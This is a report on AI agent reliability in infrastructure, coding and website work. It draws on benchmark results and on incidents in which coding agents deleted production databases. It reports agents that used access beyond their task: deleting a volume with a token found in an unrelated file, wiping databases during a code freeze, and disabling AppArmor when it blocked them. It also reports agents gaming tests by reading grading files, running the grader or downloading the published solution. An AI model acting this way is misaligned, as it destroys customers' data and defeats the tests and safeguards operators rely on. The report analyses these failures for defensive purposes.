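Some agents read the status "approved" and stopped without checking the keys behind it. Others corrected the keys but made another server unreachable. The strongest attempts typically passed 14 of the 15 checks, restoring users' access to their data but leaving a marker that showed the incident as open. Only one attempt, by Grok 4.5, closed the incident completely.

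A leftover marker does not directly harm users, but it could waste the next engineer's time. Operators can easily prevent this by listing the closing steps in the instructions or having a script carry them out. Gao's team kept the grading rules out of the agents' instructions, so some agents may not have known what the centre expected.

### Damage from looking

In another InfraBench task, an agent can destroy the data it needs just by examining it. The agent had to recover a database made with SQLite, a widely used database program, with the help of its write-ahead log. This separate file can hold recent changes before SQLite copies them into the main database. Opening the database, an obvious first step, can make SQLite process the log automatically and discard the evidence needed for the repair, so the safe method is to copy the files first.

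Of the 18 combinations, 13 made this mistake in at least one attempt. The other five, including Fable 5 and Grok 4.5, got full marks in every attempt. An operator who lets an agent run diagnostic commands without approval, but requires it for changes, could easily miss this risk because opening a database looks like a harmless way to inspect it.

Gao's team also had a language model review the agents' commands for dangerous actions. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands (0.16%), 22 of which were attempts to inspect the test itself, mostly by looking for the grading files. One combination ran the grading program, and another downloaded the published solution twice. The researchers kept these attempts in the results, so a few scores may be too high.

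The other five flagged commands were more directly dangerous. In three cases, agents deleted data or wiped a server to force a repair. In the other two, they switched off AppArmor across a storage system because one of its rules was blocking them. AppArmor is a Linux security program that restricts what other programs can do.

The 0.16% figure probably understates the danger. The audit flagged destructive file operations by only two combinations, although 13 had destroyed evidence by opening the database. Logs were available for 515 of the 648 scheduled attempts, and only one log survived for one Gemini model. The researchers also did not keep a complete record of the commands that the reviewing model judged safe. A percentage of commands is also a poor measure of severity, since an agent may run hundreds of harmless commands before the one that deletes a customer's data.

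### What a completed repair costs

The most expensive agents were not the most dependable. The table shows estimated costs for all 36 attempts, and the last column shows the total divided by the number of attempts that passed every check.

| Model | Total cost | Perfect attempts | Cost per perfect attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.5 | $0.82 | 14 | $0.06 |
| Grok 4.5 | $15.47 | 27 | $0.57 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $57.82 | 28 | $2.07 |
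| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $193.93 | 23 | $8.43 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash was expensive because it used about 228 million input tokens. In one attempt at the Pelican task, an agent took 1,630 steps and used about 60 million. An agent that keeps trying things that don't work can be expensive even at a low price per token.

The last column doesn't include the cost of failure. MiMo is extremely cheap, but it left something wrong in 22 of 36 attempts. Paying an engineer to find and repair one bad change would cost more than all of MiMo's attempts combined, so for most operators the difference in reliability matters more than the difference between six cents and two dollars.

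### One problem at a time

SREGym tests agents on 90 problems in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines and restarts programs that fail. Agents work on one problem at a time, but some problems combine several faults. Clark and colleagues ran each problem six times, three of them with noise (unrelated disturbances that soon clear up on their own).

The table compares Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Stratus, an agent designed for this kind of work. It shows how often each one fixed the problem, and how often it both fixed the problem and correctly identified its cause.

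| Agent and model | Fixed, quiet | Fixed, noisy | Fixed and diagnosed, quiet | Fixed and diagnosed, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

When agents misdiagnosed a problem, they still fixed it in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and the noise. Sometimes they recognised a symptom and applied a common remedy, and sometimes they noticed that the fault was still there and tried something else. An operator therefore can't rely on an agent's explanation just because the repair worked.

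Noise made every agent's diagnoses worse. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found, even when it was unrelated to the real fault. In several cases, they found evidence of the real cause but ignored it because it didn't fit the problem they were already investigating. Real systems are rarely free of noise, so the noisy columns are probably a better guide to how agents would perform in production.

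The agents also did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of fault. In the quiet system, Claude Code correctly diagnosed and fixed 60.8% of the 34 problems taken from older tests, but only 28.2% of the 13 problems of kinds new to SREGym. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63.7% to 17.9%. In one of the new problems, a server occasionally failed to read data from its disk. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk.

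Newer models would probably score higher. In InfraBench, replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 in Claude Code raised the average score from 52.6% to 77.2%. SREGym's overall percentages may therefore not reflect how well current agents perform, although the InfraBench result doesn't show that Sonnet 5 would diagnose a faulty disk.

### Sixty faults in an hour

Agents did far worse when new faults arrived before they had dealt with the old ones. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 60 faults in an hour into a running application, such as an online shop or a train-ticket service, with around six active at once on average. The researchers removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, and an agent got credit for a repair only if it finished before then.

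Every two minutes, the test program started the agent with the full list of alerts and the agent's saved notes, and gave it up to 110 seconds. For each fault, the agent earned a third of a point for grouping the alerts correctly, a third for naming the service and component responsible, and a third for repairing it. The agent could earn each third only if it had earned the ones before it. The final score is the average over all faults, out of 100.

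Keep-agent scored highest of the ten methods, with 41.3. It uses fixed rules to group alerts and makes one model call each time it runs. A runbook that uses no language model came second, with 33.5. It looks up each kind of alert in a table and then restarts a program, rolls back a change or adds capacity.

Almost all the points came from grouping alerts and finding causes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. One agent, Orbit, scored over 25 without attempting any repairs. Only Keep-agent took any faults through all three stages, one of 57 in one run and two of 59 in another.

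These results don't show the limits of the best agents. Tian's group chose two budget models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, because companies with many alerts have to watch their costs. The group spent less than $8 per run. The deadlines were also very tight. In SREGym's quiet system, Codex took an average of just over six minutes to finish a problem, and Claude Code took nearly twelve. Many faults in SRE-Marathon would have been gone by then, even if the agent had worked on nothing else.

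Agents also lost time on remedies that didn't work. In one run, a service failed because its settings specified a program version it couldn't use, and the correct fix was a rollback. Keep-agent rolled back about three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. In another run with the same kind of fault, Claude Code found the right service but first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the test's safety rules blocked. It ordered the rollback about two minutes before the time limit, too late for the repair to take effect.

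Agents repaired a much larger share of faults when they had fewer to repair and more time. One simple agent on Kimi K2.5 repaired 50% of the faults in runs with five, 18.3% in runs with ten, and 0.6% in the full test. But the faults in the short runs stayed until the end, and other conditions also differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fewer faults from that of extra time.

The runbook's second place is weaker evidence for making fewer model calls than it seems. Only four of the runbook's 179 actions were on a faulty service that later recovered because of a repair. With the runbook, users experienced 11% more errors and delays than when nobody did anything. That difference may be due to chance, since Orbit also took no action, yet its users experienced 7% less disruption in one set of runs.

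A comparison between Keep-agent and another method gives better support. The other method used the same instructions and retrieved information in the same way, but its model had to group the alerts itself. Keep-agent scored 41.3 to the other method's 23.5 with Kimi K2.5, and 31.3 to its 8.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Giving this well-defined part of the job to a program raised scores a lot with both models, at least on a test that awards a third of its points for that part.

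### Success once and success every time

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how dependable they are. Suppose each succeeds in 75% of its attempts at twelve tasks. Agent A always succeeds at nine of them and always fails at the other three, while Agent B has a 75% chance of success on every attempt at any task.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 75% | 75% |
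| At least one success in three attempts | 75% | 98% |
| Success in all three attempts | 75% | 42% |

The average shows how many jobs an operator who runs a large number can expect to succeed. Success in at least one of three attempts matters when somebody can compare the results and keep the best, as a developer can with code on separate branches. On a live server, the first attempt may already have done damage, so the operator needs an agent that succeeds every time. An operator could use agent A safely by keeping it away from the three tasks it can't do, but couldn't make agent B safe this way.

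*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) expresses this difference as a consistency score. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average across tasks. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.25. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

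InfraBench's results show the same difference between real agents. The last column below comes from its scores for individual tasks.

| Model | Perfect attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.8% | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.2% | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 55.6% | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.1% | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

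Opus 5 solved eight tasks every time and Kimi K2.7 Code solved only five, though each solved nine at least once. A company that advertised only its best results could therefore make the two look equal.

Rabanser's group tested 15 models on customer service and on general tasks such as web research, with five runs of each task. Consistency was low even for recent models, although the researchers turned off random word choice wherever they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways. None of the tasks involved server administration, so the scores may not apply to it.

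Most of the models handled tool failures and errors well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. A hosting company's customers can ask for the same thing in many ways, so a company that tests its pipeline with only one careful wording of a request could easily overestimate how often the pipeline will work.

Some operators may want an agent to ask for help when it is likely to fail. This requires the agent to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Newer models have generally improved at this in customer service but not on the general tasks, where some of the latest did worse than older ones. An operator should therefore check the agent's confidence against its results before using that confidence to decide when to call a person.

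### Small samples and missing comparisons

A few tasks can decide which agent ranks first in these tests. Fable 5 beat Grok 4.5 by 4.9 points in InfraBench, and nearly all of the gap came from one task, installing the Ceph storage system. In SRE-Marathon, one agent scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 on the same application under three different schedules of faults. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, but chance is much less likely to explain why agents rarely made timely repairs in SRE-Marathon.

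Odmark and colleagues tested whether an agent does better if it can read reports of past incidents. Vendors promote this ability; Microsoft, for example, describes an agent that remembers a restart from January. An early comparison suggested a 19% improvement, but the researchers traced it to selection bias, which can arise if, for example, the incidents with helpful past reports are also the easier ones. Small samples also overstated the effects about threefold. In a controlled test of three kinds of fault, the reports raised the average score by 3.9 points out of 100, which could have been chance. Only one kind showed a statistically significant improvement.

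Neither InfraBench nor SRE-Marathon tested human administrators on the same tasks, which is a serious gap in the evidence for letting agents act alone. A score of 77.8% on InfraBench is poor if experienced administrators would complete nearly all the tasks in 30 minutes, but very good if they would complete half. People would probably also struggle with 60 faults in an hour. An operator can make its own comparison by recreating faults that its staff have already repaired, giving them to the agent, and applying the same checks to both repairs.

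## How good the code, web pages and texts are

Many mistakes in code and on websites are silent errors. Code with a security flaw can run for years without an error message, and a web page with a wrong price still loads normally. A failed server repair usually becomes obvious soon, because the program stays down or the alert returns.

### Working code and safe code

Suppose the toy shop wants a page where customers can look up their orders. A functional test, which checks that a program does its job, logs in as a customer, opens that customer's order, number 481, and confirms that the right order appears. But if the code never checks who placed an order, any customer can change 481 to 482 in the page's URL and read a stranger's name and address. The test misses this flaw because it only opens the customer's own order.

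Some researchers therefore also attack the finished program. *BaxBench* (2025) has models write the server side of 28 web applications in 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. It tests whether each program works, then runs attacks written by security experts against it. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to create AutoBaxBench, which has 40 more applications with their own tests and attacks. The model's new attacks on the original applications exposed flaws in more than twice as many programs as the experts' attacks did. Security scores on these tests are therefore upper limits, because a program that survives one set of attacks can still fail against another.

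Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested newer agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real security flaws. Each task in their test, LSCBench, gives the agent a project with some code removed, from a single function to a whole group of files, and a description of what the missing code should do. The description never mentions security. Hidden tests then check whether the program works and whether an attack on the original flaw still succeeds.

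| Test | Strongest models tested | Highest share that worked | Highest share that worked and was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 60% |
| AutoBaxBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 36% |
| LSCBench | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.3% | 25.1% |

Other tests show a similar gap between working code and secure code. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that in a run on BaxBench's 28 applications, 26 worked and 17 were also secure. In April 2026, the best security score on the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* from Endor Labs, which sells security software, was 24%, and the combination that achieved it scored 84.9% for function. Claude Fable 5.1 has since taken first place on both measures, according to Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*.

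Every LSCBench task covers a place where human developers once made a security mistake, and the selection favoured harder cases, so the 25.1% doesn't mean that three quarters of ordinary code is unsafe. The result is worrying mainly because the functional tests gave so little indication of the security problems.

In one task, the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java program that imports data from an uploaded archive. It wrote 207 lines, tested them and fixed a problem with damaged archives. The program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi K3 had read the data with a function that can create any type of object specified in the uploaded file, so an attacker may be able to take over the server. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the function and passed all the tests.

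Agents did best when careful programming alone could prevent the flaw. On tasks about memory errors, such as writing past the end of a reserved space, 34.3% of the six models' solutions worked and were secure, compared with 0.7% on tasks about revealing private information. Whether a page may show a customer's address depends on a policy, and the task descriptions didn't state one.

The results for PHP matter most for WordPress sites. Only 10.4% of the PHP solutions both worked and were secure, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 20%. The PHP tasks contained many of the harder kinds of flaw, so the language itself may not be the cause of the low scores.

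### Asking for secure code

On LSCBench, adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro barely improved.

In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each build 100 web applications twice, with and without a paragraph of security requirements. With the requirements, automatic scanners reported about a third fewer problems, although Andročec didn't confirm that attackers could exploit them. The agents also often added login systems to applications that had no users, because the requirements mentioned passwords and sessions. The applications declared roughly twice as many outside software packages. Flaws can be discovered in those packages later, so the operator has fewer flaws to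 fix in the agents' own code but more packages to keep up to date.

Using models from several vendors might help too. In LSCBench, at least one of the six models produced a working and secure solution for 44% of the tasks, while the best single model did so for 25.1%. But the researchers could run hidden tests to find the working and secure solution among the six, and a pipeline would need its own way to recognise it.

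Work on a customer's site often involves extending older code, which may already be unsafe. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents repeat flaws from surrounding code in the code they write, and that a model's skill at finding flaws poorly predicts how safely it writes code. In LSCBench, agents that filled in one function of an existing program were no more likely to produce a secure result than those that rebuilt many files.

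### Flaws in sites already online

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined 200 public web applications written at least 90% by AI. Agents searched the code for flaws, and two of the researchers reviewed the findings that survived automatic checks. They confirmed 1,186 flaws and found at least one in 91% of the applications. About two thirds were of high or critical severity. The study covered only AI-built applications, so it can't show whether human programmers would have done better.

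On many websites built with Lovable, a service that creates sites from written descriptions, an attacker could read users' data without logging in. The sites' databases had inadequate rules for which rows of data each visitor could read. The flaw is publicly recorded as CVE-2025-48757, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

A site builder that repeats an error can spread it to far more applications than one programmer could. Lovable, one such builder, reported more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026.

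### Three ways to edit a website

An agent can edit a website through its files, a browser or its content management system, which lets people publish pages without writing code. WordPress has about 60% of the market for these systems, according to *Plug 'n' Pray* (2026).

An agent can send the content management system a request such as "replace the text of page 12", and the system checks the user's rights before it saves the change. An agent that edits the files can also change the layout or a plugin's code, but one missing bracket can take down every page. Working through a browser requires no special interface, but a redesign can cause the agent to make mistakes. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) tests for this by giving agents the same WordPress content under two themes, or visual designs.

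AI agents can work on posts, pages, comments, categories, tags and media in WordPress.com's content management system, according to PPC Land's *WordPress.com write capabilities let AI agents edit your live site*. An agent can draft an article, approve comments or add missing image descriptions. The draft setting mentioned earlier covers only new posts and pages. Gilbane, a publication about content technology, reports that changes to published pages go live immediately, with a warning. Deleting a category or tag is permanent, according to webhosting.today.

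So this setting would protect the toy shop from a mistake in an agent's new post about its Christmas hours, but not from a mistake in the same sentence on the home page, which is already public.

On other WordPress sites, the safeguards depend on the product that connects the agent. The plugin *Agent Abilities for MCP* offers 153 operations, all off until the owner turns them on. TeamDay's *AI WordPress Management* advertises an agent that writes a blog post and publishes it after one request.

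### Damage to the rest of the site

An agent can make the requested change but break something else. *ProductWebBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 320 tasks that change an existing site's code and 80 that build a site in stages. A simulated customer reveals the requests one at a time. After each round of edits, a program opens the site in a browser, tries the new features and repeats the checks the site passed earlier.

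Only 198 of 8,737 runs (2.3%) met every requirement without breaking anything. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, did so in 3.5% of its runs. The test is strict, since a single failed check fails the whole task. GPT-5.5 passed the highest share of individual checks, 61.7%. The test didn't include newer models such as Fable 5.

The models completed all the requested work in 674 of the editing runs. In 190 of these (28.2%), the site still failed another check, for example because a page was blank or the content was wider than the screen. Some of these faults may have existed before the edit. There were enough records to tell in 586 of the completed runs, and the model broke something that had worked in 18.3% of those.

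A program has to use the page as well as read it, but in 29.5% of the runs where the right elements were on the page, those elements didn't work properly when the program clicked or typed. Telling the model to leave everything else unchanged raised the share of checks passed by 7.8 percentage points, and limiting its history to five turns lowered it by 9.4. Adding screenshots made no clear difference.

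### False statements that look right

A browser test can find a blank page but can't check whether a sentence is true. "We open 10 to 6" and "We open 9 to 6" have the same grammar and fit the same space, so a program needs a reliable record of the hours to tell which is correct, such as the customer's message in call 10 of the toy shop's pipeline.

Prices on a shop's website are fairly easy to check against its database, though checking a phrase such as "half price until Sunday" also requires the discount rules. Legal notices are harder to check because a sentence such as "You can return any toy within 14 days" might be right in one country and wrong in another, or wrong only for personalised toys. A second model that reads the notice without the law and the shop's policy can judge only whether it sounds plausible.

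The final texts in the experiment by Jamshidi and colleagues scored only 0.769 out of 1 for factual accuracy, even on well-known subjects such as photosynthesis. A model's training data covers photosynthesis extensively but probably doesn't include a particular shop's Christmas hours, so the model has to guess the hours if it isn't given them.

A tour company in Australia published a much larger error in July 2025, when its Tasmania Tours website recommended Weldborough Hot Springs, which don't exist. The AI-generated article promised "therapeutic minerals" and included AI-generated pictures, according to The Independent's *Tourists flock to fake hot springs created by AI*. It listed the springs beside real ones elsewhere in Tasmania (Euronews, 2026), which probably made them more believable.

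Particle.news' *AI Travel Blog Invents Tasmanian 'Hot Springs,' Sending Tourists to Remote Town* reports that an AI-generated article on a tour company's website described hot springs in Tasmania that don't exist. From September, a hotel in Weldborough received about five calls a day from people looking for the springs, and others came in person. The owner of the tour company said an outside contractor had produced the article, and he removed all the site's AI-generated posts. Great Walks' *Tour website's AI sends visitors to Tassie hotspots that don’t exist* (2026) reports that the company admitted its AI had "completely messed up".

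A spelling or link checker would have missed the article's error. Comparing the place names with an official list would probably have caught it with almost no effort, but somebody would have had to think of that check in advance.

### How cheaply a program can check each kind of work

The three kinds of work differ in how much a program can check without a person's help.

| Work | Cheap to check | Easy to miss |
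|---|---|---|
| Server administration | Whether a program runs, which version it is, whether a backup opens | A repair that won't survive a restart |
| Programming | Whether the code runs and gives the expected results | A security flaw that no test covers |
| Website content | Broken links, blank pages, prices that differ from the database | A false claim that no record contradicts |

These differences can matter more than the quality of the model. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its jobs wrong in each kind of work. A check that catches 90% of the errors in server jobs leaves 5 faulty jobs in 1,000 unnoticed, while one that catches only 20% of the errors in website texts leaves 40. To reduce those 40 to 5 without a better check, the agent's error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

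Server jobs whose results a program can check directly, such as a PHP upgrade on a staging copy, are the easiest to leave unattended. The checks also have to cover what happens after a restart, because agents in InfraBench often made repairs that wouldn't last.

An operator can let an agent write code alone on a separate branch, but passing tests is a weak reason to release code that handles logins, payments, uploaded files or customer data. Automatic scanners find some flaws and miss others. *Plug 'n' Pray* cites a study of 11 WordPress plugins that scan for unsafe plugins, and none of the 11 found every unsafe plugin. Changing a button's colour is much less risky, and a browser test can cover most of that risk.

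An operator can have a program check some of the facts in website texts. For a shop's opening hours, the model writes "We open {hours} until 23 December", and the program fills in the hours from the shop's records and rejects any times that the model wrote itself. The program can also insert legal notices in fixed wording that a lawyer has approved.

Descriptions of products, places and people are harder to check this way because their claims rarely match a field in a database. They are the riskiest texts to publish without human review. Saving them as drafts helps only if the reviewer knows the subject well enough to notice mistakes.

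## Cases in which agents destroyed live data

Since mid-2025, coding agents have deleted several live databases and apparently taken one Amazon service offline. A deleted database is harder to fix than a false sentence on a website, because restoring it requires a copy. In a few cases, the owner or supplier has published enough detail to follow events step by step.

### PocketOS and the domain token

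PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database at Railway, which hosts other firms' programs and data. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, posted an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

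1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that works like a disk. Nobody had asked for this.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway's API a single request to delete the volume. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation.
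5. The volume held the production database. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS loaded a backup that was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent customers were missing from the database, although the payment service was still billing them.

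According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Crane announced on Sunday that the missing data had been recovered. He and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of the two men making contact. By then Crane had waited more than 30 hours for an answer. On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps extra backups at another site in case of disasters, and that the customer has all its data back.

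Some reports still describe a permanent loss. Techzine wrote that PocketOS couldn't fully recover its recent data, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a list of incidents, mentions "significant data loss". Both probably rely on Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery. Reports also disagree about the date. Leib implies that the deletion happened on Saturday, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives 24 April, which matches Crane's post. The OECD entry attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, but Crane never says what the task was.

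Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane says that every token gives complete control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, such as staging, though he admits that the token-creation process didn't make the choice obvious. These tokens limit where a program can act, but Railway describes none that allows only changes to domains, which is what Crane thought he had.

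When a person deleted a volume on Railway's website, Railway kept the data for 48 hours, but the older API route that the agent used had no such delay. A week later, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API now also have the 48-hour delay.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. In a reply he calls a confession, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model answers such a question by generating plausible text from the conversation so far. That conversation included the rules and the deletion, so the model was likely to produce a matching apology whatever had caused the mistake. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* also advised caution about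 the parts of the story that come from the chatbot. A log of everything the agent read and ran before the deletion would be better evidence. It might show, for example, how the agent came to specify the production volume, which Crane's post doesn't explain.

### DataTalks.Club and the old state file

Unlike anyone at PocketOS, Alexey Grigorev asked his agent to delete something, and he watched it prepare the deletion. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers data engineering courses. On the night of 26 February 2026, while moving a different website to AWS, he lost the club's course platform, with two and a half years of homework, projects and results. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he blames himself.

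Grigorev wanted the new site to share the course platform's network, which would save $5 to $10 a month. The agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the two apart, but he put both in one Terraform setup. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left that file on the old one.

At about 10 p.m., Grigorev let the agent run Terraform on the new computer. Without the state file, Terraform treated every resource as missing and began to build a second copy of everything. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates.

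The agent started to delete them through AWS's command line. Meanwhile, Grigorev fetched the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the two sets of resources. He didn't notice that the agent then unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent wrote that `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes what the state file lists, would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought this sounded reasonable and let the agent run the command. It deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform.

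Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but the missing file alone only produced duplicates. The platform disappeared because the file came back while the agent was deleting things. The command ran with a different list from the one it was right for, much as the toy shop's upgrade ran with the wrong hour in its record. Terraform worked as designed, so it gave no error message.

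AWS had deleted the automatic backups too, because the request told it to. Grigorev bought a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and AWS found a copy that he couldn't see in his own account. It restored that copy 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he is embarrassed because he teaches Terraform. Since he already knew the tool well enough to teach it, knowing it better probably wouldn't have prevented the deletion. He now reads every plan and runs every command himself.

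### Replit and Amazon's Kiro

An earlier case drew attention to the problem in July 2025, when an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools, deleted a live database belonging to the software business SaaStr. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent did this during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the program. SOFX, citing a public list of AI incidents, says the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

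When questioned, the agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. Like the PocketOS confession, this is generated text, and "panicked" explains very little. The agent could still delete the database during the freeze, so the freeze was evidently an instruction to the agent that nothing in the system enforced.

The Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Its account, which Amazon disputes, was based on four unnamed people who knew about the matter. One of them said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, resolve an issue without intervention, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The newspaper also claimed that Kiro chose to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working on, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro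 Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

In its reply, Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer asked about it. It calls the newspaper's report of a second incident entirely false. An Amazon spokesperson said that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

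These accounts are partly compatible. In its statement, Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption, but not that Kiro deleted the environment. Excessive permissions do no harm until someone or something misuses them, so the permissions and the agent's choice may both have contributed. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to emphasise the permissions. It has since required a colleague's review for access to production, which suggests that engineers could previously work there without one.

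### The deletions of July 2026

Newer models have caused similar losses. In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped a personal website's database within ten minutes. Supabase hosted the database. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the story in Russian.

The developer was reworking pages that compare software tools and had connected the agent directly to the live database, allowing it to run commands and fix problems with the site's data. The agent used Prisma, a program that manages the structure of databases, and ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a structure. To make the comparison, Prisma can use a shadow database, a scratch area that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database.

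Prisma then emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of instructions. All 22 tables were affected. The site lost its user records, its reviews and almost 130 entries about tools. The tables for blog posts and API keys no longer existed, because the outdated instructions didn't include them. The agent soon stopped and told the developer that the database was gone. Much of the content was recovered from backups and other sources, but the developer had to rebuild the site.

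A rule that stops commands with "delete" or "destroy" in their names would not have blocked this command. In InfraBench's SQLite task, agents similarly destroyed evidence by opening a database. Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, published on Prisma's own blog, that losses of this general kind are failures of tools, not agents. That is a fair criticism of a comparison command that can empty a database, but the agent still chose the wrong address.

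OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol drew several complaints in the same month. The AI Incident Database lists the loss of developer Bruno Lemos's production database on 13 July. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes reports from three developers, one of whom said the damage began after the agent had finished the requested task. OpenAI had documented related behaviour in its tests before it released the model.

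Willison (2026) reproduces OpenAI's explanation for a handful of cases in which the model deleted files. Most occurred when users had given the coding agent Codex full access and turned off the sandbox, which confines a program to a limited area of the computer. The model tried to point `$HOME`, the setting that holds the location of a user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This explanation fits lost files on a developer's own computer better than a lost production database.

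### Which barriers were missing

The table compares the cases with the most detail. A dash means that no figure is given here.

| Case | What people asked for | What the agent did | Access it had | Missing barrier | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A routine task in staging | Deleted the production volume | A token for the whole Railway account | A token limited to staging; a delay before deletion | All data, according to Railway |
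| DataTalks.Club | Deletion of duplicate resources | Ran `terraform destroy` with the old state file | Terraform and AWS commands on the live system | A separate setup for the new site; a check of the deletion list | The database, after 24 hours |
| SaaStr | No changes during a freeze | Deleted the live database | The live database | A freeze that the system enforced | – |
| Cost Explorer | A fix for an issue | Reportedly deleted the environment to re-create it | A role with misconfigured permissions | Mandatory review by a colleague | The service, after a reported 13 hours |
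| Supabase site | New comparison pages | Named the live database as scratch space | Direct access to the live database | A separate test database | Much of the content |

In every case in the table, the agent had working access to production, even where the task didn't need it. In three of them, the deletion also hit something other than its apparent target, which was a staging volume at PocketOS, a set of duplicates at DataTalks.Club and a scratch database on the Supabase site. None of these accounts describes an agent that wanted to destroy customer data. Adversa AI, a security company that studied nine cases, similarly found that the agents' aims were usually correct and boring, such as clearing a cache, and that the damage came from details such as how the command line interprets a path.

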